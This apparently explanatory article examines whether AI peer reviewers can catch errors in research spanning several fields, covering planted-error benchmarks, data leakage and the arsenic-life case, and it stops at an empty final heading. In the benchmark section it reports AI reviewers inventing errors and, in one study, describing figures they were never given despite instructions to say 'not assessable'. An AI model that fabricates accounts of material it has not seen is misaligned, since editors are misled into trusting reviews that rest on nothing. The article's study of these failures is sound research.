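# Can AI reviewers catch errors in research that spans several fields?

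## What claims fall between fields, and what would it take to catch an error in one?

In peer review, researchers who know a subject criticise a paper on it before a journal publishes it. The journal's editor first decides whether a submission deserves review and, if so, sends it to a few outside experts. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's faults, usually alone and often anonymously. The editor weighs the reports, then accepts the paper, asks for changes or rejects it. Publishers generally keep reviewers from conferring because they think an editor can judge separate opinions more easily.

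Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to instructions, now do some of this work. An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools and other models, that reads a paper and writes criticisms of it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems reached production scale in 2026. They are appealing for research that spans fields because their training text comes from a great many literatures, while a human specialist has usually read deeply in one. Whether that breadth helps depends on the kind of mistake, particularly on how the knowledge needed to see it is spread among people.

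### Why editors choose reviewers by field

Under Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*, editors seek at least two reviewers for a research paper and choose them mainly for in-depth knowledge of its subject or methods. Someone who works with a method every day knows which results are plausible and which shortcuts are harmless. Much of this knowledge consists of field norms, the often unwritten practices that specialists accept as normal.

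The standard advice for a paper that spans fields is to list the kinds of expertise it needs and look for experts in each, as editors are told to do in *How to Select Reviewers*, a guide from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). Such reviewers can be hard to find. Nicolas Fiorini, an academic editor at the journal PLOS ONE, told its publisher, PLOS, that for papers in two domains he often has to rely on people who know only one. *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research* (Vesma, 2026) quotes a social science editor who sometimes sends eighty to a hundred invitations to get a couple of reviewers, and who does not try to match them finely to disciplines. Springer asks reviewers to name any part of a paper they could not assess, so an editor may at least learn of a gap in the review.

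### Three kinds of claim

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Researchers want to predict hospital admissions for breathing trouble from satellite maps of air pollution. They divide a region into 10,000 squares, each a kilometre wide, and record a pollution figure and an admission rate for every square. They train a machine-learning model to predict admissions from pollution on 9,000 squares picked at random (the training data), then test it on the other 1,000 (the test data). The predictions fit well, and the researchers conclude that the model will work about as well in other regions, where nobody has collected hospital records.

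The pollution figure rests on a claim from atmospheric science. A satellite reading reflects the particles in the whole column of air between the ground and the satellite, but people breathe only the bottom of that column. *Daily PM2.5 concentration estimates by county, ZIP code, and census tract* (Reid, Considine and colleagues, 2021), which estimated fine-particle pollution across 11 western US states, therefore added weather data, including the height of the atmosphere's lowest layer, which helps to scale a satellite reading to ground level. Suppose the invented paper skipped this step, and the editor found one reviewer in machine learning and one in public health. The claim that the satellite reading reflects pollution at ground level would then be an *uncovered claim*, which is a claim that belongs to one field in a paper whose reviewers all come from other fields. An atmospheric scientist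 would probably have noticed the omission on a first reading.

The random split is a serious flaw, but a reviewer needs facts from two fields to see it. An atmospheric scientist knows that neighbouring squares are nearly alike, because the same air drifts over both. A machine-learning specialist knows that test data must be independent of training data, because otherwise a model can score well by reproducing what it has already seen. A square inside the map has eight neighbours, and with nine squares in ten going to training, the chance that all eight landed in the test set is 0.1 to the eighth power, or one in a hundred million. Practically every test square therefore touches a training square with nearly the same pollution and, very likely, a similar admission rate. The model can do well by repeating the neighbouring square's admission rate. It can't do that in a region without hospital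 records, where it is meant to be used, so the reported accuracy is inflated for that purpose. The accuracy figure is a *combined-knowledge claim*, one that a reviewer can check only by putting together facts from two or more fields.

A very similar error occurred in the mapping of tropical forests. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) took inventory data on 11.8 million trees in central Africa, grouped them into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares and trained a model to predict the weight of living wood from satellite and environmental data. They measured its success by R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. When they split the squares at random into training and test sets, R² was 0.53. When they held out whole clusters of squares instead, it fell to 0.14, and the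 typical error was 77.5 tonnes per hectare, against 82 for guessing the average everywhere. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the one with all the satellite data, which is good evidence that the original model had mostly learned where each square was. Random splits had been common practice in this kind of mapping for a decade, so quite a few reviewers had presumably accepted one.

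The effect is not always so large. Reid and colleagues also tested their pollution model with observations split at random and again with all the readings from each monitoring station kept on the same side of the split. For their 2008–2018 model, R² was 0.72 with the random split and 0.58 with the station-based split. For a version covering 2008–2016 with an extra source of data, it was 0.73 and 0.66. They note that most earlier studies of this type had reported only the random split. A reviewer who spots the problem therefore knows the direction of the error, but somebody still has to run the station-based test to learn its size.

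The forest case also shows that a claim that once fell between fields can later fall within one. Ploton and colleagues point out that by 2020 statistical ecologists had thoroughly documented the problem with random splits. If an editor knows that literature and invites a statistical ecologist to review the paper, the split is an ordinary single-field question.

Suppose the invented paper used hospital records from a few dense clusters of squares to fill in the rest of the same map, rather than to predict for a new region. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, find no agreement on the right test for such cases. A random split works when the training points are scattered at random over the area, and a split by location suits predictions for somewhere new, but most real maps fall in between. For those maps, a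 random split tends to make the model look better than it is, and a split by location tends to make it look worse. One camp has argued that random splits ignore how alike neighbouring squares are, while another has published a paper arguing that the split by location "is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy". Linnenbrink and colleagues propose a compromise, not yet a convention, in which the distances between test and training points resemble the distances over which the model will have to predict.

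The accuracy of this second map is an *unsettled claim*, one for which no field yet has an agreed standard of evidence. Such claims seem to be common where fields meet. *Assessing Interdisciplinary Work at the Frontier* (Boix Mansilla and Gardner, 2003) draws on interviews with 60 researchers at institutes known for combining disciplines. They said that disciplines bring conflicting standards, and that in new territory, working out how to judge the results is part of the research. One of them, Doyne Farmer, said that economists think much less of computer models than physicists do and value mathematical proof more. A reviewer cannot simply mark an unsettled claim wrong. It is probably most useful to say that the standard is in dispute and ask to see the result under each of the rival tests.

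### When another specialist helps

When no reviewer covers a claim, adding the right specialist solves the problem. The editor of the invented paper invites an atmospheric scientist, who asks how the authors inferred what the air is like at street level from data on a whole column of air.

The same invitation may not help with the random split. The atmospheric scientist reads that the authors held out a tenth of the squares at random and assumes this is routine machine learning. The machine-learning specialist sees a table of 10,000 rows and a textbook split. Both can write careful, accurate reports, and the editor will find the error in neither, because reviewers report faults and have no reason to list background facts that seem obvious to them. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (McLeish and Strang, 2016) makes the general point that assembling an expert from each discipline to review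 a research proposal does not guarantee that anyone evaluates the whole.

Letting the reviewers talk would help only if they brought up the right facts. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member of a group gets some shared facts and at least one private fact. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and nobody knows that the others hold different information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 such tasks to teams of language models. In one, a group must choose where to send people in an emergency. One member knows that the water in a river is just below a bridge, another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, and only the two facts together rule out the bridge. Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single models that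 had all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. People had the same trouble on three of the tasks, with groups choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

These puzzles were built to mislead, and reviewing a paper is a less structured task, so we shouldn't expect the same percentages there. How the teams failed seems more relevant. The models could use a private fact once a teammate had stated it, but they did not ask what the others might know, and larger groups did worse. A simple, fixed procedure for exchanging information improved the results substantially. For the invented paper, that might mean an editor asking the atmospheric scientist how similar two neighbouring squares are and passing the answer to the machine-learning specialist.

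### What an AI reviewer is made of

People build AI reviewers in quite different ways, and Zubeldia and colleagues compared the main forms on the same papers. In the simplest, a model receives the paper and a one-sentence prompt (the user's instruction) to write a report as a journal referee would. A more elaborate form uses the same model with a structured prompt, which in their study had 978 lines on what to check and how.

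An agent works in a loop, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last, and it can use tools. The researchers used Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, and let it read files, run Python programs, do symbolic algebra and fetch other papers.

Their own system, Skepthical, divides the work among several models. The first part looks for general problems. Two models from different companies write separate reports, a model from a third company merges them, and another model adds an open-ended reading of the paper. The second part checks equations with computer algebra, the third checks numbers by running code, and the fourth retrieves the cited papers and compares them with what the authors say about them.

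The reviewer's form affects what it could do about the random split. A model with a single prompt can argue only from the text. A long prompt can include a question about whether test and training data are independent for that kind of data, but then the person who wrote the prompt has already combined some of the knowledge from the two fields. If the authors have released their data, an agent could hold out whole blocks of the map, run the model again and report the new accuracy. In Skepthical, the part that looks for general problems would have to catch the error, since the split involves no faulty equation, sum or citation. A designer could also divide the roles by field, with one model playing the atmospheric scientist and another the machine-learning specialist. That might bring back the difficulty of the hidden-profile teams, even though each model was probably trained on both literatures.

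### How researchers keep score

The *detection rate* is the share of known errors that a reviewer reports. Nobody has a full list of the errors in a real paper, so experimenters usually insert their own, called *planted errors*. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Three language models read each review and decided by majority vote whether it had identified the planted error.

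A *false positive* is a reported error that isn't actually an error. The detection rate means little without a count of false positives, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every error. To get that count, Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review copies with no planted errors. Published preprints may contain mistakes of their own, so the team couldn't assume every complaint about these copies was false. They had each definite complaint checked, by doing the calculations where possible, and sorted the complaints into real problems, false positives and ambiguous cases.

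*Critique overlap* is the share of criticisms that two reviews of the same paper have in common. The figure depends on the denominator. If one review makes 8 criticisms, another makes 12, and 4 appear in both, the overlap is 50% of the shorter review, 33% of the longer, or 25% of the 16 distinct criticisms. Low overlap can mean that the reviewers complement each other or that one of them is mostly wrong. Two reviewers with no criticisms in common can also both miss the same error, such as the random split.

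Planted errors of this sort are local and clear-cut, and a reader who knows one field can find most of them. A high detection rate is therefore good evidence that a reviewer can catch misprinted numbers and misquoted sources, but weaker evidence that it can catch errors in claims that require knowledge of several fields to check. No detection rate can be calculated for unsettled claims, because there is no agreed list of errors.

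### Reasons for hope and for doubt

The random split illustrates the case for optimism about AI reviewers. The two facts that expose the error are each elementary in their own field, and a model trained on both literatures has very likely encountered both many times. It doesn't have to find a colleague or guess what the colleague knows, so it is like the single model with all the facts in the experiment by Li and colleagues. AI reviewers were also competitive with even the top-rated human reviewers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists rated reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals.

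However, a model that has read two facts may still fail to connect them when it needs to. The single models in the hidden-profile tasks were given a short list containing every relevant fact, whereas a model reading a forty-page paper has to work out which of the many things it has read matter. Reading also may not replace practice, because unwritten field norms are hard to learn from text. The same 45 scientists found that AI reviewers had a limited grasp of the methodological conventions of subfields. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of 72 student data-analysis projects, supports this concern. The AI reviewers caught technical mistakes that human reviewers had often overlooked, but fell short on criticism that drew on knowledge of the subject.

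Models may also share gaps because they learned from much the same text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the systems together found 93. The seven that all of them missed were passages he had deleted. That looks like a shared blind spot for omissions, though seven cases are few. It would matter for the invented paper if its authors had left out how they divided the squares.

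## How well do human reviewers judge work that spans fields?

Human reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in papers, even in papers from their own field. In the best-known test, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The papers were published clinical trials with the authors' names removed, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. The team had planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

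On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). They were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in the way a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, against fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Some reviewers received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-study package. The training helped a little at first, but ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes new forms of peer review, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

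Journals usually assign more than one reviewer to a paper, and they tend to raise different points. If every error were equally easy to find and each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding it, three reviewers would together find 1 − 0.71³, or 64%, of the errors. The real figure must be lower, because some errors are much harder to find than others and all three reviewers will tend to miss those.

These counts probably understate what reviewers notice. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described a similar test in which 300 reviewers received a paper with eight planted errors and nobody reported more than five. One of the 300 replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. That report would have served an editor well, though it scored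 three out of eight. However, reviewers do no better with errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a smaller test with reviewers from leading machine-learning conferences. His team planted one error in each of three papers, ranging from blatant to extremely subtle. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) gives the results for the blatant error, as reported in a talk. Of 79 reviewers, 54 made no comment on the section with the error, 19 thought it was sound and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". The other five are unaccounted for, but even if all of them caught the error, the detection rate was under 8%.

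Neither experiment used papers that span fields or compared reviewers working in their own field with reviewers working outside it. Reviewers are unlikely to do better outside their own field, so a third is probably too high a baseline for cross-field work.

Editors generally assume that a reviewer with the right background will write a good review. Alam and Patel (2015), in *Peer review*, say that the journal BMC Medicine picks reviewers by reputation and expertise, and they call the belief behind this widespread but untested. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, reports that no type of formal training or experience predicted who did well. The study suggests that credentials are a poor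 guide to who will be careful, but because all 306 reviewed for one specialty journal, it can't show what happens when nobody on a panel knows one of the subjects a paper covers.

### Data leakage

As machine learning has spread into many other sciences, so has a type of mistake called *data leakage*. It occurs when information about the test data influences how researchers build a model, which makes the model's test score too high. The random split of neighbouring map squares is one form of leakage, but others don't involve maps.

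Suppose researchers measure 10,000 substances in the blood of 100 patients, half of whom have a certain illness, and none of the substances is related to it. By chance alone, about 24 will still have a correlation with the illness stronger than 0.3, positive or negative. The researchers keep those 24 and discard the rest. Then they set aside 20 patients as test data, train a model on the other 80, and find that it predicts illness in the 20 far better than a coin toss would. This happens because they used data from the 20 test patients when choosing which substances to keep. If they had set those patients aside first and chosen substances using only the other 80, the model would have been right about half the time.

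A machine-learning specialist could catch this from the order of the steps, without knowing any medicine. If the paper has only medical reviewers, it is an uncovered claim. Other leaks are harder to see. For example, a model might predict from health records which patients have high blood pressure, using the code for a drug as one input. A doctor knows that physicians prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, so the code nearly gives away the answer. A machine-learning specialist knows that such an input makes the test meaningless, but may not know what the drug is for. The model's accuracy is therefore a combined-knowledge claim.

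In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected surveys in which researchers had looked for such errors in their own fields. Seventeen of those surveys, from 15 fields including toxicology, radiology and IT operations, together list 275 papers with leakage or related faults. The faults appeared in all 62 of the radiology papers examined, all 17 of the satellite imaging papers, and 53 of the 100 neuropsychiatry papers. The researchers chose their papers in different ways and for different purposes, so these figures don't give a rate for science as a whole, but they show that the problem recurred in fields that had borrowed the same tools.

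Some of this may be ordinary carelessness. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) checked 49 papers that used machine learning to predict software defects and found simple arithmetical or statistical errors, such as probabilities that don't add up to one, in 22 of them. Spotting such errors doesn't require knowledge of a second field. So when a reviewer overlooks a leak, the cause could be missing knowledge or just a quick reading, and we can't tell which from counts of flawed papers.

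### The arsenic life paper

The "arsenic life" case is more informative because some of the reviews are public. In December 2010 the journal Science published a paper online by Felisa Wolfe-Simon, a NASA astrobiology fellow, and 11 colleagues. They had grown GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California, in a broth with plenty of arsenic and only traces of phosphorus. All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. The team concluded that GFAJ-1 could use arsenic instead and had built some into its DNA.

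Three reviewers had recommended the paper. USA Today later obtained their reports through a freedom-of-information request, and Sandwalk's *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013) reprints excerpts. The first reviewer went through the techniques, which included mass spectrometry and radioactive labelling, called them straightforward, and had "only a few minor points" about presentation. The second praised the "many lines of evidence". The third called the review "a rare pleasure" and thought the authors had chosen the right methods and obtained solid data.

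*Science* doesn't name its reviewers, so what is known about the fields of those who reviewed the arsenic paper comes mostly from Steven Benner, a chemist who had seen the reviews. He said the reviewers were not biochemists and did not ask the right questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists skeptical about organism said to survive on arsenic* (2010). Benner, Bains and Seager (2013), in *Models and Standards of Proof in Cross-Disciplinary Science*, add that the paper went through the journal's "planetary science" track. Both accounts depend on Benner, who was sceptical from the start, but nobody seems to have contradicted him on this point.

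Specialists began to object within days. Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist, argued on her blog that the broth contained enough phosphorus for the bacteria to live on. She also thought the team's method of preparing the DNA could have left it contaminated with arsenic from outside the cells. The next day Alex Bradley, a biogeochemist, pointed out that the paper's results contradicted its conclusion. Water breaks the chemical links in DNA within minutes if they are made with arsenic, whereas links made with phosphorus last for millions of years. The DNA was still intact after the researchers had extracted it and separated it in a gel containing water, so Bradley concluded that its backbone must be made with phosphorus.

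Redfield's objections were about uncovered claims, which a microbiologist could check alone. Bradley's objection was closer to a combined-knowledge claim, since it required knowing both the chemistry of arsenic and what happens to DNA in the laboratory. However, several chemists found the same problem by reading the methods closely.

Critics disagreed about how much expertise the journal had lacked. Rudy Baum, writing for a chemistry magazine's blog and quoted by Yong (2010) in *Arsenic Bacteria 4*, thought that one chemist familiar with nucleic acids would have stopped the paper from being published as it was. *The Agency That Cried "Awesome!"*, a post on the blog Astrogator's Logs, called for at least four reviewers: a microbiologist who knew organisms from extreme environments, a molecular biologist, a biochemist and a biophysicist. A chemistry professor replied that the list should also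 include an inorganic chemist. Baum's proposal would take little effort, but most editors would struggle to fill the longer list, given how many invitations they already send.

The paper's faults were harder to catch before publication than they seem in hindsight. Thousands of people read it after NASA announced it at a press conference, and those who found faults wrote about them. A group of three reviewers was much less likely to include the right person. But the objections came quickly and relied on standard knowledge, which suggests that a suitable specialist would have had a good chance of raising them during review.

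Later experiments supported the critics. Science printed the paper in June 2011 with eight technical comments, and in 2012 it published two studies by other laboratories. Science Chronicle's *At long last, Science retracts controversial, hyped up paper on ‘arsenic life’* (2025) summarises both studies. One team found that GFAJ-1 needed a low level of phosphate, the form of phosphorus that cells use, to grow. The other found that adding arsenic did not help it grow, and detected only a trace of arsenic in its DNA.

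Science retracted the paper in July 2025. Its editors acknowledged that their peer review and their own decisions had led to the publication of seriously flawed work, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). They did not allege misconduct. Most of the authors objected and stood by their data. One of them, Ariel Anbar, said that the team had answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that scientists were entitled to interpret the data in more than one way. Benner thought the paper was wrong but still opposed the retraction because he didn't want journals to withdraw honest mistakes, according to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*.

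### Different standards of proof

Benner and colleagues think reviewers in each field judged the same data by how surprising the claim seemed, which depended on what was already known in that field. They don't think the reviewers were simply careless.

Arsenic and phosphorus are in the same column of the periodic table, and geologists often see them substitute for each other. In some minerals, one gradually replaces the other. Someone trained on such minerals would not find it strange for a bacterium from an arsenic-rich lake to have arsenic in its DNA. Physicists are used to choosing between two hypotheses that start out about equally likely, such as that a star has a planet or that it doesn't. The arsenic measurements favoured one hypothesis, so the burden of proof seemed to move to the doubters.

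Biologists were more suspicious, because GFAJ-1 was closely related to well-studied bacteria with normal DNA. Chemists had the strongest grounds for doubt, since every known molecule of the relevant type fell apart quickly in water. A stable version would have meant that much of what chemists had measured was wrong.

People who agree about the data can still reach very different conclusions. Suppose the arsenic measurements were 100 times as likely if the DNA contained arsenic as if it didn't. A physicist who began at even odds should end up at 100 to 1 in favour, while a chemist who began at a million to one against should end up at 10,000 to one against. Both reason correctly, but the chemist starts with relevant facts that the physicist lacks. These numbers are invented, and the chemists also had the evidence from the gel.

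Chemistry had a standard for judging the claim that the DNA contained arsenic, so the claim was not unsettled in the sense used earlier. The reviewers apparently applied a different standard. A reviewer who does this may feel no uncertainty and so have nothing to flag to the editor.

In Scientific American's *Arsenic DNA, chemistry and the problem of differing standards of proof*, chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar recommends including at least one specialist from every discipline that a paper draws on. He also suggests testing a surprising result against the strongest objection from any field before turning to weaker ones. The second idea seems useful even when an editor can't find a reviewer from every field, because it directs attention to the field whose established findings the claim would most undermine if true.

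### Absent experts and the editors who don't miss them

An editor who wants to follow Jogalekar's advice must first know which disciplines matter. Treating the arsenic paper as planetary science made planetary scientists look like the natural reviewers, though its central claim was about chemical bonds. Sanders (2025), in *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good*, argues that the editor lacked the expertise to handle the paper. Sanders, a biologist, had campaigned for the retraction and writes as a partisan, but any editor could face the same difficulty, because recognizing that a paper needs a chemist's review takes some knowledge of chemistry.

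Deference can make gaps in expertise harder to notice. Sanders thinks the editors found it hard to reject senior authors' assurances that the data were reliable. Yet one of those authors, the physicist Paul Davies, had written that he dropped chemistry at 16. Reviewers who reach a passage outside their subject may similarly assume that a co-author has checked it or that the editor has sent it to someone else. They usually work alone, so they can't easily find out.

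The evidence that reviewers defer to absent experts is mostly anecdotal. The third arsenic reviewer credited the authors with choosing the right methods, which is consistent with deference, but a reviewer who had examined the methods and misjudged them could have written the same words. Shah's result is also a reason for caution, because nineteen machine-learning reviewers accepted a blatant error in their own field, where there was no absent expert to defer to.

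Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) describes a proposal that would take some of the burden off a single editor. Authors would submit a paper to two journals in different fields at once, and the journals would both review it and publish it jointly. Each editor would know one of the fields well, which should help with uncovered claims. The proposal would help less with combined-knowledge claims unless the two sets of reviewers shared what they knew.

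### Do reviewers undervalue work that spans fields?

Reviewers can also reject good work because it doesn't look like the work they know. Researchers who cross fields often complain of this. Hyrynsalmi, Liebel and colleagues (2025), in *Not real or too soft?*, surveyed 73 software-engineering researchers, many of whom combined the subject with psychology, education or the study of how people use computers. At least 27 had received negative feedback from other researchers about their interdisciplinary focus. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and negative feedback is sometimes deserved, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers experience than of how often reviewers are unfair.

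Funding decisions give some support to the complaint. Bromham and colleagues (2016) found that more interdisciplinary research proposals were less successful in winning grants. Seeber and colleagues found that the penalty was smaller when single-discipline panels did not judge the proposals. In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research: Disparate outcomes for topic and knowledge base*, Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) review both studies and note that they relied on the fields that applicants declared. They also warn that proposals differ from finished papers, since reviewers of a proposal have no results to judge.

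Xiang and colleagues then studied 128,950 finished manuscripts submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics Publishing between 2018 and 2022. Most earlier studies had looked only at published papers, which leaves out the ones that reviewers turned down. The team measured breadth of topic by the mixture of disciplines in a manuscript's title and abstract, and breadth of knowledge base by the mixture of disciplines in the works it cited.

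A manuscript whose references were one standard deviation broader (a typical amount of variation between manuscripts) had a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, while one whose topic was one standard deviation broader had a 1.2 point lower chance. Reviews followed the same pattern, with the share of positive reviews 0.7 points higher for broader references and 0.4 points lower for broader topics.

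The penalty for a broad topic disappeared when the references were broad too, and there was no penalty for either kind of breadth at journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary. In *Study: Does interdisciplinarity pay off?*, Hindi (2025) quotes Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers, who suggested that a paper on a broad topic has to please several audiences, while broad references bring in a larger pool of information. That explanation is plausible, but the data are observational, and papers on broad topics may also be weaker on average because their authors have to master more material. Nobody checked the manuscripts independently for errors, so a lower acceptance rate could reflect prejudice, sound judgement or some of each.

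Other evidence suggests that journals don't consistently penalize breadth. *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) compared 122 working papers that eventually appeared in journals with 115 that had not. The published ones were slightly more interdisciplinary, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Xiang and colleagues cite studies in which moderately interdisciplinary papers received more citations than narrower ones, especially in the long run.

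Broad references may help a paper because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, references are partly meant to persuade readers that the authors know the relevant literature. A reviewer may take citations from an unfamiliar field as a sign of mastery without being able to tell whether the authors have understood them. A study listed by Retraction Watch found that one in six scientific papers mischaracterise work they cite. Reviewers could thus judge a paper too harshly because its topic is unfamiliar, while accepting its unfamiliar evidence too easily.

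## How many known errors do AI reviewers find, and how many do they invent?

The best AI reviewers found about 70% of the planted errors in two tests from 2026. That is more than twice the share of major errors that the BMJ's reviewers found in their test, but the errors were too different for a direct comparison. AI reviewers generally do worse on mistakes that authors made themselves than on planted ones. They also report many errors that aren't there, which is a serious problem for an editor who can't tell which ones are real.

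### How a planted-error test works

Experimenters used to write planted errors by hand, but most now use language models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a program first searched each paper's source file for places that could hold an error, such as an equation or the description of an experiment. A language model chose some of these places, rewrote them to introduce errors and explained each error. The team then filtered out edits that overlapped or garbled the file, and a second model discarded those that looked like misprints or did no harm. The remaining edits went into the paper.

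The AI reviewer reads the altered paper and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage. A comment counts as a detection if its quotation contains the altered text and if another language model, the judge, marks the comment as explaining the same error.

Both the planting and the judging of errors can go wrong. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and considered 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) gave two judges the same reports, written by OpenAI's model o3. o3 was credited with finding the known error in 80.4% of the papers when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but in 50.2% when o3 judged its own reports. Gemini sometimes counted a report as referring to the known error when nothing in the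 text showed that it did.

Even a well-made planted error may not resemble a natural one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a language model may write the kind of mistake that other language models easily notice. Planted errors also tend to contradict the rest of the paper. Suppose an experimenter raises the accuracy figure in the abstract of the invented pollution paper but leaves the results table unchanged. Anyone can catch that by comparing the two numbers, without knowing anything about satellites or machine learning. The random split creates no such contradiction, because the researchers thought it was sound and described it consistently throughout the paper. To plant an error like that, an experimenter would have to know both fields and rewrite much of the paper, and none of the tests described here set out to do so.

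### Planted errors, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

In an early test, Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 short computer science papers. Language models found seven of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

A much larger experiment, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025), examined the reasoning that connects a paper's results to its conclusions. The researchers had a language model make 391 flawed copies of 133 papers on artificial intelligence. In some, a finding claimed more than the evidence supported. For example, a claim to beat certain earlier speech models became a claim to beat all existing models. In others, the conclusion mentioned a result that no experiment had produced, or a number was changed so that it no longer supported the conclusion. The researchers also made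 540 copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling in place of American.

The researchers then compared the AI reviews of each copy with the review of the original. A reviewer that detected the flaws should have written more critical reviews of the flawed copies, with lower scores and more discussion of soundness. None of the 12 set-ups, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits. To check that the method could detect a reaction, the researchers also built an artificial reviewer that had information on every flaw. It added one comment and lowered the score, and the method clearly detected the difference.

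Newer systems do somewhat better on these errors. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an AI reviewer that logs each claim in the paper under review and marks it as supported, weak or still to be verified. This reviewer found 27% of the errors, and the next best system found 21%.

In November 2025, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, including Nihar Shah) tested AI models on papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 insert errors that undermined a main claim, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Liu and Shah had found that GPT-4 missed more errors when simply told to review a paper, so the team asked the models directly to find errors. Each model listed the passages most likely to contain an error, with its best guess first.

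GPT 5 scored highest, with the planted error among its first three guesses in 19.2% of cases and among its first ten in 39.1%. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 reached 35.2% within ten guesses, while Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 19% and 24%. The team had first tried an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but dropped it because it often reported no errors.

By June 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring much higher in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. It found 59.8% of the errors they planted when given a single prompt, and 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, a system that goes through a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. OpenAIReview caught 85.2% of the errors in experimental design and analysis, such as confusing cause with effect, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign.

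The errors in that test came from eight subject areas, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics, which is an encouraging sign that AI reviewers can handle a range of fields. But each paper came from a single subject area, and a careful reader with general scientific training could probably spot many of the design errors.

The 39% and 72% detection rates, reported seven months apart, aren't directly comparable because the two teams planted different errors and counted detections differently. Results also vary widely between models available at the same time. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026), Alharbi tested two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both more than a year old by then. They found 12.1% of 145 errors planted in machine-learning papers, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to make cross-checks, such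 as comparing the numbers in the abstract with the tables. With the ordinary prompt, they caught none of the errors that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

Alharbi also left out the figures in half of the runs. The models had instructions to write "not assessable" when a figure was missing, but half of the reviews from these runs described figures that the models had never received. An editor would take such a description as a sign that the reviewer had seen the figure. When the models did receive the figures, they found fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores.

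A fairer way to measure progress is to give successive models the same papers, as Litvak did with his ten psychology papers between March and June 2026. With a setting for longer reasoning, GPT-5.4 found 56 of the 100 planted errors and GPT-5.5 found 71. But Claude Opus went from 59 errors with version 4.6 to 52 with version 4.8. Litvak warns against reading much into a gap of a few errors. The scores also depend on how hard he made the test. He replaced his first set of errors because the models found them too easily, and the new ones were subtler, some made by deleting text.

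The models in these tests are all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably find more of the known errors. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that reviewers were already using these two models widely by late 2026.

### Errors that authors made themselves

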